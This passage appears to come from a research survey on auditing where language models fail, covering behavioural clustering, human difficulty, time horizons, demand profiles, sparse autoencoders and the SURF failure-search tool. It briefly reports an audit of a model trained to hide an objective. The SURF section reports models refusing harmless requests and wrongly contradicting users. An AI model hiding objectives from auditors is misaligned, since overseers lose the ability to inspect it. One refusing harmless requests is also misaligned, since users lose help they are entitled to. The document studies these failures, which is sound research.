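To avoid testing the clusters on the models used to build them, Saban leaves out one model at a time, builds the clusters from the other 17, and tries to find the clusters where the left-out model is weakest.

One experiment tested how well the clusters could be ranked by running the new model on only a small sample of tasks. The table compares ways of choosing the sample. The score is Kendall's tau, the share of cluster pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.81 means about 90% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.34 means about 67%.

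| How the sample is chosen | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread over benchmarks | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Spread over difficulty levels | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Tasks that models disagree on most | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Most informative according to IRT | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Spread over behavioural clusters | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

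With 50 tasks, spreading the sample over behavioural clusters worked best, while spreading it over difficulty levels was no better than choosing at random. The experiment favours the clusters, though, so this isn't clear evidence that model-derived structure is more useful than difficulty. The goal was to rank those same clusters, which gives an advantage to a method that samples from every one. A leading model had also failed all the tasks, which left less difference in difficulty to exploit. The difficulty levels probably also came from the models' own success rates, since most of these benchmarks have no human difficulty scores.

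The advantage is limited to small samples. At 100 tasks, spreading the sample over benchmarks did about as well as the clusters, and a benchmark is a human-defined label that takes no work to obtain. The clusters' score also fell from 0.81 to 0.74 when the sample doubled from 50 to 100 tasks, which suggests that the peak at 50 was partly luck.

In another experiment, Saban predicted whether the left-out model would fail more than half of the tasks in each cluster, without running it. Copying the results of the most similar other model gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of all the other models. The majority vote reflects only how hard a cluster is for models in general, so the difference is better evidence that models have distinct weaknesses and share them with similar models. Accuracy varied by model, however. A related method that used the five most similar models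 had an AUC of 1.00 for GPT-4o mini but 0.51, about chance, for Yi-34B.

Behavioural clusters can also recover a human-defined attribute that the software was never given. Saban applied the method to 363 conversation tasks with zero to six levels of depth. One cluster contained 162 tasks, mostly at the greatest depth, and all five models failed them. The very high silhouette score of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because five pass/fail results allow only 32 different records, so many tasks will have identical ones. But the link with depth is informative, and shows that clustering can find a kind of difficulty.

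### Near-identical prompts

Clustering tasks by their text assumes that a model that fails one task will tend to fail similar ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption directly on recent models. Each of the benchmark's 136 prompt families has an original and three small variations, which change the names, clause order or layout but keep the task and its difficulty the same. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt.

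Failing one prompt in a family only weakly predicted failing the other three, although a model that lacked the skill the family tests should fail all four. For the top 12 models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20, where 0 means failures are independent and 1 means they always occur together.

A model's success rate on whole families of prompts shows the same pattern. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of solving the same prompt four times in a row. If the four prompts in a family failed independently, the chance of solving all of them four times in a row would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. If they always failed together, it would be about 93.8%. The measured value was 80.5%, much closer to the value expected under independence.

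Depending on the model, 61% to 85% of families with at least one failed attempt had failures on only one of the four prompts. Suppose a model always fails that prompt and always solves the other three. If a text embedder places the four together, the group will have an error rate of 25%, which hides the prompt that always fails. Smaller clusters will help only if they separate nearly identical prompts.

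A human label for the skill has the same limitation, because all four prompts test the same skill. Broader labels, such as whether a prompt includes an image, do reveal some failures. The nine best models solved 83% to 97% of the text-only families on every attempt, but only 64% to 89% of the families with images. An auditor who sorted the prompts by this attribute would find a real failure region, though it would contain many prompts that the models solve reliably.

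The records of other models were more specific. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed a random prompt in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, which accounted for 78 failures, while the other three prompts together had 11. Something about that variation evidently makes it hard for models. A behavioural signature would single out the variation, although its general meaning and the skill it tests don't identify what makes it hard.

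Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the correlation might differ for ordinary questions. The best models also failed only a small percentage of attempts, and rare failures are more likely to look like isolated slips. The result is strong evidence against assuming that near-identical prompts fail together, but models with larger gaps in their skills could show more agreement within families.

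### When behaviour hides the subject

Clustering by behaviour can also lose information. Gole and Dacon, in *The Semantic Gap in Behavioral Embeddings*, show this with students instead of models. They used 15.8 million answers from a UK online platform for secondary-school mathematics to build a 50-dimensional embedding for each of 1,869 questions, based on which students answered which questions correctly. They then compared the distances between these embeddings with the similarity of the questions' meanings, as measured by a text embedder.

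Questions that were close together in the behavioural embedding were no more similar in meaning than random pairs (correlation 0.000). When the researchers grouped the questions into 50 clusters, the questions in a cluster had similar failure rates but covered different topics. For example, the method matched a question on subtracting negative numbers with one on simplifying algebraic fractions, though they shared only a failure rate of 52%.

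Difficulty seems to vary most here, so the distances hide the topic. This reverses the earlier worked example, where the distances hid difficulty because topic and wording varied most. Among 433 questions with high failure rates and many answers, however, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.01 even within groups of similar difficulty, so difficulty is not the whole explanation.

The method may have removed some of the information about topics. It recorded only whether an answer was correct, although the wrong answer a student chooses often indicates a particular misconception. Most students also answered only some of the questions, which made the matrix sparse. If the software treated unanswered questions as wrong answers, the embedding would partly reflect how many students had tried each question.

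The loss of topic mattered when Gole and Dacon had GPT-4o mini write hints for students, using related questions as background. Another run of GPT-4o mini rated the hints at 3.36 out of 5 when the related questions came from the behavioural embedding, 3.94 when they came from the text embedder, and 4.27 with no related questions at all. Choosing 20 questions by meaning and then the best 5 of those by behaviour gave 4.78. However, GPT-4o rated that last set of hints, so part of the improvement could come from GPT-4o giving higher ratings than GPT-4o mini.

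An auditor can follow the same order, sorting tasks by topic first and then comparing behaviour within each topic. This keeps the subject visible while still allowing the effect of difficulty to show up. In the example of 1,000 problems, it would have revealed the weakness on harder problems that was present in every topic.

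## Comparisons with people: does human difficulty predict model failure?

Sorting tasks by human difficulty exposes a weakness only if the model fails more often on the tasks that people find hard. In the example of 1,000 mathematics problems, this was true by assumption. In practice, the broad kinds of task that are hard for people are usually hard for models too, but this is much less consistent for individual items.

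*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) reports that tasks that were easy for people were also easier for the language models in the study. But even the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy tasks where they made no errors or where people reliably noticed the errors. Newer models were also much more likely to give a wrong answer than to avoid a question. Unlike people, the models did not avoid questions more often as difficulty rose.

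Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar examples from models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hand-picked examples show that such failures occur, but not how often. The best current models still miss a few of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, which are easy for people.

### Exams and competitions

Exam boards test their questions on real students, which gives a good measure of how hard people find them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used four sets of such questions to test more than 20 language models. Each model received a question with its correct answer and had to estimate how hard students would find the question.

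| Exam | Questions | Source of student difficulty | Average correlation with models' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | Results of over 300 medical students per question | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | IRT | 0.30 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | Three levels | 0.29 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | Three levels | 0.41 |

The overall average was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. Asking the models to imagine weak, average and strong students, and averaging the answers, raised the overall figure to 0.35. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so consulting several models doesn't remove the error.

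These correlations are low compared with those from the probes, which exceeded 0.8 when predicting the human difficulty of competition problems. The questions were different, but a model's activations may well contain information about difficulty that is missing from its stated estimates.

The models' estimates of difficulty don't show which questions they get wrong, so Li and colleagues also had the models take the exams and fitted an IRT formula to their right and wrong answers. Difficulty measured this way agreed with student difficulty even less than the models' estimates did, and many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurement, because it can't rank the questions that every model answers correctly against one another. Still, on these exams, student difficulty would have been a poor guide for an auditor trying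 to find what the models got wrong.

Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, found an even sharper contrast on very hard mathematics. They ran six language models on 360 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, that experts rate 7, 8 or 9 on a ten-point difficulty scale. Human contestants' scores followed these levels closely, with a correlation of 0.80, but the models' accuracy was about the same at all three. The length of the models' solutions and the probabilities they assigned to their own words had correlations below 0.10 with the expert level.

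On two broader collections, HARP and Omni-MATH, some of these measures correlated with expert difficulty at around 0.35 to 0.40. The Putnam problems cover a narrow range of difficulty, which would weaken any correlation, but human scores still differed clearly between levels, so the narrow range can't fully explain why the models' accuracy stayed flat. Sorting the Putnam problems by expert level would have revealed no weak spot in these six models. They were mostly small, including several with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stronger models might show a different pattern.

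### Word puzzles

In the New York Times Spelling Bee, players make words from seven letters, and each word must include the central letter. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared people and models on 58 of these puzzles. The puzzles had 2,710 answers, and the researchers knew what share of 10,000 solvers had found each one. They tested 39 model configurations from three families, varying the model's size and how much it could write or reason before answering.

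The correlation between human and model difficulty was between 0.28 and 0.42. In some extreme cases, 83% to 91% of people found the words "data", "loll" and "acai", while the models missed them 94% to 98% of the time. Tuck and Verma suggest that the models rely too much on typical letter patterns, and so miss common words with unusual spellings.

Although the correlation was modest, an auditor who sorted the answers by human difficulty would have clearly seen large differences in success rate. From the easiest quarter to the hardest, the share of words found fell by a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5-mini and 19 for the smallest Qwen model.

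Word length revealed a weakness in small models that human difficulty would have largely missed. From the shortest words to the longest, success fell by a factor of up to 71 for small models but only 1.3 for people. The human solvers could look up the lengths and first letters of the remaining words, which may have helped them most with long words. Even so, people can easily name and measure length, so an auditor can use a human-defined attribute without relying on what people find hard.

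### Children's cognitive tasks

Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) show in *LEVANTE-bench* that how well human difficulty predicts model failure depends on whether one compares whole tasks or single items. They gave 22 vision-language models six tests that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had taken in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The tests covered mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, pattern puzzles, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has been turned).

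Models tended to do worse on the tests that children found harder, and this agreement was closer for more capable models. However, a correlation over six tests is imprecise, and even the best models' results matched the children's less closely than results from random halves of the children matched each other. Models did very well on vocabulary and were roughly at chance on mental rotation.

Within each test, model accuracy mostly had a small positive correlation with how easy children found the items. Children did relatively better than the models on addition and relatively worse on fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate, while the models did better with three-dimensional ones, but all the models were close to guessing, so that difference means little. An auditor could therefore use the children's results to choose which kinds of test to examine, but they would be much less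 useful for finding the weak items within a test.

### What a modest correlation can hide

Human difficulty can be useful for an audit even if its correlation with model failure is only 0.3 or 0.4. Suppose a model solves 950 of 1,000 tasks, and all 50 of its failures are among the 100 tasks that people find hardest. If the failures fall at random within those 100, the rank correlation between human difficulty and failure is only about 0.36. But the hardest tenth has an error rate of 50% and a coverage of 100%, so it is an excellent failure region.

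The correlation is low because most tasks are tied as successes. By the earlier formula for pass/fail records, the correlation for a model that solves 95% of its tasks can't exceed 0.38, even if human difficulty predicts its failures perfectly. For a model that solves 99%, the limit is 0.17.

An auditor therefore learns more from error rates at each level of difficulty than from a correlation over all items. Of the two studies above that compare success by level, the Spelling Bee study found that success fell steeply as human difficulty rose, while the Putnam study found no fall.

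### Completion time and AI agents

For AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, researchers often measure human difficulty by how long a skilled person takes. The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a research organisation. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half of the time. They estimated o3's horizon at around 110 minutes, and found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

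The usual calculation assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β is how much harder tasks become each time their length doubles. The formula treats every doubling alike, whether from 2 to 4 minutes or from 2 to 4 hours.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight except for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also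 predicted success on new families of tasks better than the straight line did, by all 12 of their measures.

Nguyen and Fithian judge the overall link between human time and model difficulty by comparing it with a reference line at which time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. They consider the link strong, so time probably explains about half of the variation or more across the whole set. Up to roughly half could still be unexplained, and time explains very little in the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

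Repeated attempts also show that tasks that take people the same time differ a good deal in how hard they are for a given model. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its attempts at hour-long tasks. It might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the others. With six attempts per task, the results for a task would be all successes or all failures only 3% of the time in the first case, and always in the second. If human time fully determined a model's chance of success, about 60% of the sets of attempts in METR's data would have been all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. An auditor can therefore use human time to estimate how many hour-long tasks a model will fail, but not to predict which ones.

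Some of the unexplained variation comes from the human times. METR usually has about four people attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. The problem is worst for long tasks. METR (2026) reports measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. These tasks matter most for current models because the strongest models complete most of the shorter tasks.

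Outside software, human completion time can be a much weaker predictor of model success. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found little connection between the two on video understanding and on a broad range of workplace tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some spatial and physical reasoning tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, while other tasks would take people an extremely long time and AI very little. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead predicts human completion time from a difficulty scale based on models' results. That would avoid the need to time people, but it relies on tasks that are harder for models also taking people longer.

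### Why single difficulty scores break down

A single difficulty score combines everything that makes a task hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. Someone who gets each addition right 95% of the time will pass it only about 60% of the time. The exercise is much harder than a single addition, but it requires no more skill at arithmetic. Multiple-choice answers make a task easier, because someone without the skill can guess correctly.

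Skills needed for the same task can also be nearly unrelated. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which different AI agents gave conflicting reports. The correlation between success at finding the relevant visual evidence and success at resolving the conflict was only 0.02, although many tasks required both. A single score on a task that requires both can't show which skill a model lacks.

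Averaging several measures can remove useful information. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their own answers on seven scales, including confidence, effort and pleasantness. The average of the seven ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone, with an AUC 0.07 to 0.12 lower. Classifiers that could weight the ratings separately raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.17. These ratings came from models rather than people, but combining relevant and irrelevant demands into one human difficulty score could similarly weaken predictions.

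Scores also depend on the population that produced them, and a model's training may not resemble the education of any group of people. Using models as the population doesn't solve this. In the version published in Nature, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier studies that looked for common factors behind the benchmark results of groups of language models. One found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and the other found a single general factor.

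Human difficulty scores stop being useful for predicting a model's failures when the model solves nearly every item they cover. In mathematics, Tan and colleagues could not calculate a correlation between children's difficulty and the performance of GPT 5.3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because both models answered every item correctly. The scores still ranked the items by difficulty for children.

### One item with a score and with a profile

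A profile lists each demand of a task separately. Zhou and colleagues rate each demand on a scale that starts at 0, where 0 means the task doesn't require the skill. They define a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which the model succeeds half of the time, provided that no other demand is higher.

Zhou and colleagues describe a logic puzzle in which the solver must work out what follows about groups A and E if every A is a B, B and C overlap, C and D share no members, and every D is an E. They suggest the puzzle might need level 4 logical reasoning and level 0 mind modelling (working out what other people think). The table adds two more scales, a made-up question about a dense passage of text, and two made-up models. Suppose half of the people who try each item get it right, so the two items are equally hard for people.

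| | Mind modelling | Logical reasoning | Verbal comprehension | Quantitative reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands of the logic item | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Demands of the passage item | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Abilities of model A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Abilities of model B | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The single score gives no reason to expect different results on the two items, and the totals don't distinguish the models. The profile predicts that model A will fail the logic item, because its logical reasoning is two levels below what the item demands. Assume that success depends only on the scale where the model's level is lowest relative to the item's demand, and that each level changes the log-odds of success by 1.5. Model A then has a 5% chance on the logic item and an 82% chance on the passage item. Model B has an 82% chance on the logic item and an 18% chance on the passage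 item.

No single difficulty ranking of the two items can be right for both models. The profile also explains why model A fails the logic item. Raising its logical reasoning from 2 to 5 would raise its chance of success to 82%, while improving its comprehension would have no effect. In real tasks, unlike in this example, a strength in one skill can sometimes make up for a weakness in another.

### Predicting failures from demands and from embeddings

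Zhou and colleagues tested whether such profiles predict real failures. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses 18 demand scales that cover reasoning, comprehension, several fields of knowledge, how unusual the task is, and how much work it takes. They had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and added a rating of how hard each answer is to guess. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people on a sample of questions, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

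For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from these 19 numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a random forest that used question embeddings from GloVe, a separate and much older method that gives each word a fixed vector. They also compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model they fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The table shows the average AUC across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

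| Questions used for testing | Demand ratings | GloVe embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the human-defined demands had only a small advantage over the embeddings. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the gap was large, and the embeddings did no better than chance. This would be expected if the embeddings mostly helped the predictor recognise which task a question came from. Knowing that a model does badly on one chemistry benchmark helps predict its results on other questions from that benchmark, but is of little use for a new set of legal questions. A demand such as level 4 logical reasoning can mean the same thing for both the chemistry and the legal questions.

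The comparison is weaker evidence against embeddings in general. The GloVe predictor averaged the word vectors in each question, so it ignored word order and would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same vector. A modern text embedder or the audited model's own activations might do much better. The fine-tuned Llama is a stronger baseline, and the demand ratings beat it by only 0.02 on new tasks and 0.06 on new benchmarks. All three predictors also learned from the audited model's past results, which plain clustering doesn't use.

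The embedding scores for some models were well below 0.5, such as 0.40 for GPT-4o on unfamiliar benchmarks. This can happen even when the embeddings contain no misleading information. Leaving an easy benchmark out of training lowers the average success rate in the remaining data, so a predictor that relies only on that average will predict too low a success rate for the benchmark. Leaving out a hard one has the opposite effect. Pooling the results can then push an uninformative predictor's score below chance.

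The demand ratings also don't measure human difficulty directly. People wrote the scales, but no person had to attempt the questions, and one of the 19 numbers describes how easy the answer is to guess. The results therefore support predicting model failure from human-defined attributes more than from human solve rates. The profile doesn't need to be very detailed, since Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales were enough for comparable predictions.

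Profiles can also predict failures less well when too few questions are hard for the model. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUC of the demand ratings fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of o1's drop to a shortage of very hard questions, because the best models still had a fair chance of success at the highest level. Current models are far stronger than o1, so predicting their failures would require harder questions and scales with higher levels.

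### When to sort by human difficulty

Human difficulty is a sensible first attribute when the tasks range from easy to very hard, the model still fails a fair share of them, and the people who supplied the scores had the relevant training. It requires no access to the model's activations, and its meaning is clear without interpreting a cluster. It works best when tasks are compared within each topic, so that a weakness in one subject isn't mistaken for a weakness on hard tasks.

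Human difficulty is a misleading guide when people and the model find tasks hard for different reasons, as with long words in the Spelling Bee. The model can then have a weak spot even if its error rate is the same at every level of human difficulty. In that case, the auditor needs to sort tasks by their specific demands or use the model's own past results, which gave better predictions than human difficulty for GPT-OSS-20B.

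A small test is often enough to tell whether a model fails more on tasks that people find hard. If a model fails 4% of easy tasks and 36% of hard ones, running it on 100 of each will measure those rates with standard errors of about 2 and 5 percentage points, so the difference will be obvious. Showing that the model is reliable on easy tasks takes far more tests. A model that makes no errors on 100 easy tasks could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 errors in a million uses.

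## Auditing: what to conclude from clusters, probes and features

An auditor who clusters the tasks and finds similar error rates in every cluster has learned that the model's average performance doesn't vary much between those clusters. The model could still have a failure region. How much the auditor can conclude depends on how low the error rates are, how many tasks each cluster contains, and what the audit is for.

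### What equal error rates rule out

Suppose a cluster has an error rate e, and some group of tasks inside it has a higher error rate r. The group can't contain more errors than the whole cluster, so its share of the cluster is at most

e / r

If every cluster has an error rate of 20%, a group with an error rate of 60% could include up to a third of all tasks, and a group that the model always gets wrong could include up to a fifth. If every cluster has an error rate of 2%, a group with an error rate of 60% can include at most one in thirty tasks. Equal error rates across clusters therefore don't rule out a large group of failures unless those rates are low.

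These limits assume that the measured error rates are exact, but a cluster of 50 tasks with a true error rate of 5% will show no errors about 8% of the time. The limits also apply only to the kinds of task in the test set, and a model may fail badly on other kinds.

### Discovering, testing and explaining

Auditors examine a model's internals for three purposes, which need different evidence.

One purpose of an audit is to discover failures that nobody has thought of. Clusters and learned features suit this purpose because the auditor doesn't have to specify in advance what to look for. The result is a hypothesis, and a few false alarms do little harm if the auditor checks each one. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that there are no such failures, since the method may have grouped the tasks by something other than what makes the model fail.

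An audit can also test for a failure that someone has already named, such as poor performance on problems with many steps. The direct test is to sort existing tasks by that attribute, or write new ones that vary in it, and compare error rates. This doesn't require an embedding. A cluster audit that found nothing can't replace this test.

The third is to explain a known failure by finding what in the input, the activations or the training data produced it. The auditor has to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure changes too, because a correlation isn't enough to establish the cause.

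The difference between discovery and testing mattered in an audit summarised in *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights, March 25*, in which several teams tried to find an objective that researchers had trained a model to hide. The team with only ordinary API access failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, data analysis and sparse autoencoder features were the most effective, while keyword searches required knowing what to look for. The comparison wasn't blinded, and real models may not have a single hidden objective that is as easy to trace.

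### What sparse autoencoder features add

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, f lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to keep the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while only a few features are active at once. A language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most and writes a label for it.

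Features have an advantage over k-means clusters because they can overlap. K-means puts a triangle problem with a long solution in one cluster, usually with other triangle problems. An SAE can represent the same problem with one feature for triangles and another for long solutions. An auditor could then find that the model does badly on problems with long solutions in every topic.

This works only if the dictionary contains the relevant feature, which it may not. SAE training, like k-means, minimises squared error. In the earlier worked example, difficulty held 0.7% of the variance within a topic, so leaving it out would barely affect the reconstruction. An SAE that can use only a few features at a time may well use them for wording instead. A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries has more room for minor properties than 25 clusters do, but it may still lack an entry for difficulty.

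### The competency-gaps study

The most direct use of SAE features to find weak spots comes from Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*. Their method breaks benchmark results down by learned concept, meaning an SAE feature and its label. For each task, they average a concept's activation over the tokens of the input. The model's score on the concept is then

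score = Σ mᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the concept's average activation on task i and mᵢ is the model's result on that task, from 0 to 1. Suppose a concept has an activation of 0.4 on one task that the model fails and 0.1 on each of four tasks that it solves. The model solves 80% of these tasks, but its score on the concept is 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%, because the failed task involves the concept most.

The score is the average of separate scores for each benchmark, so a large benchmark counts no more than a small one. A second measure, coverage, compares a concept's total activation in a benchmark with the average for all concepts. It shows which concepts the benchmark barely tests.

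Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they used an SAE with about 65,000 features and a main set of ten benchmarks. The model scored well on concepts related to programming and offering help, but badly on those related to politely declining requests, lengths of time, palindromes and the addition sign. The ten benchmarks never activated 314 of the concepts, including some about legal compliance or an assistant explaining its limitations.

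The coverage results have some independent support. The method found that SWE-Bench, a set of real programming problems, has little coverage of compilers and computer security. None of the twelve software projects behind the benchmark is a compiler or a security project, so the gap is real. Clustering the existing tasks could not reveal it, because there are no compiler or security tasks to cluster.

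The evidence for the model's weaknesses is less convincing. Bohacek and colleagues point out that several low-scoring concepts match weaknesses that earlier researchers described. But with tens of thousands of labels to choose from, some of the lowest would probably match a known weakness by chance. They also found that removing the 100 tasks most closely tied to the best-scoring concepts lowered the median score by 0.6%, and removing those tied to the worst-scoring concepts raised it by 1.3%. One would expect these changes from removing tasks that the model mostly gets right or mostly gets wrong, whatever the labels mean.

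The labels can also be misleading. Most of the benchmarks don't test whether the model is good at declining requests, so a low score on "politely reject" means only that the model tended to give wrong benchmark answers when that feature was active. Another low-scoring concept concerned adjusting the contrast of images, although the model can't process images. Tutorials and metadata about image editing had activated it. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts to be relevant, depending on the benchmark.

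Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge a problem they call the hard-question confound. A concept may score low only because it is active on the hardest tasks, just as calculus looked like a weakness in the earlier example because most of its problems were hard. Comparing concepts within each level of difficulty would remove most of this effect, but that requires difficulty scores, so the learned concepts can't fully replace the human-defined attribute.

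### Known concepts and unknown ones

SAEs have done poorly in several comparisons with simpler methods. *SAEBench* (2025) tests SAEs on tasks such as detecting concepts and separating unrelated ones, and reports that baseline methods beat them on several. *AxBench* (2025) reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering language models.

A linear probe has an advantage at detecting a known concept because it learns from labelled examples. An SAE learns its directions without labels, so it may split the concept between several features or mix it with something else.

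How often a combination of features identifies a concept better than any single feature depends on the type of SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for 15 known concepts, which were image classes and review star ratings. In ReLU SAEs, combinations did better for 13 of the 15. But for 12 of the 15, the best result across both types of SAE came from a single feature in a Top-K SAE, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

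The size of an SAE's dictionary can also affect whether an audit finds a weakness. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), larger SAEs may learn narrower, combined concepts instead of just adding those that smaller SAEs lack. A weakness on geometry problems might therefore show up in one feature of a small dictionary but be spread over ten features of a large one, each with too few tasks to stand out.

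*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts the negative results but argues that they concern tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept. A researcher who is still looking for the concept has no labels to train a probe on. The paper surveys successful uses of SAEs and finds that in these the researcher did not know the concept in advance. It suggests that auditors could use SAEs to find unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs.

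This is a sensible division of labour, but it still matters for discovery that SAEs detect known concepts less well than probes do. If an SAE splits or misses concepts that researchers can check, it probably does the same to some that they can't. A feature with a high error rate is therefore worth investigating, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model has no weakness.

For discovery, the main alternative to an SAE is a separate text embedder. Bohacek and colleagues give two reasons for preferring SAE concepts, but test neither directly. First, the individual dimensions of a text embedding are hard to interpret, which matters to an auditor who has to read the results. Second, an external embedding doesn't reflect anything in the audited model. Their own results weaken the second reason, because they found similar broad themes when they analysed Llama's performance using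 the activations and SAE of a different model, Gemma 2 2B. Those themes may therefore describe the tasks more than they describe Llama.

An SAE can also take the model's behaviour as input. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for places where two language models perform differently. It joins each word's embedding to the probabilities the models gave that word, and trains an SAE on the combined vector. The balance between embedding and probabilities is likely to matter, as with Domino on images.

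### Searching by attribute

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses written descriptions of prompts to search for failures that arise from how post-training data is assembled. Developers combine separate collections of data, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, and a model can learn accidental patterns in them. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model gave the right sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

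If a model fails on one simple sum, clustering prompts by meaning would probably group that prompt with other simple sums, most of which the model answers correctly, so the failure could go unnoticed. Murray and colleagues' search tool, SURF, instead combines attributes such as "the query is in Russian" or an instruction to answer only yes or no. A language model, not a person, extracted these attributes from a large set of training prompts, but people can read them and check whether a prompt has them. The auditor first describes a type of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and SURF then looks for the conditions that trigger it.

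In each round, a language model typically writes 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The audited model answers them, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. The software keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives every attribute the weight

w(a) = sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have attribute a

An attribute found in two prompts with scores of 91 and 73 has a weight of 164, while one found only in a prompt with a score of 31 has a weight of 31. In the next round, the search will pick the first attribute about five times as often. The search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds, and the researchers typically run 15 searches in parallel.

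The table shows what share of the 75 final prompts in each experiment led to a real failure.

| Type of failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
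| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Needless mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

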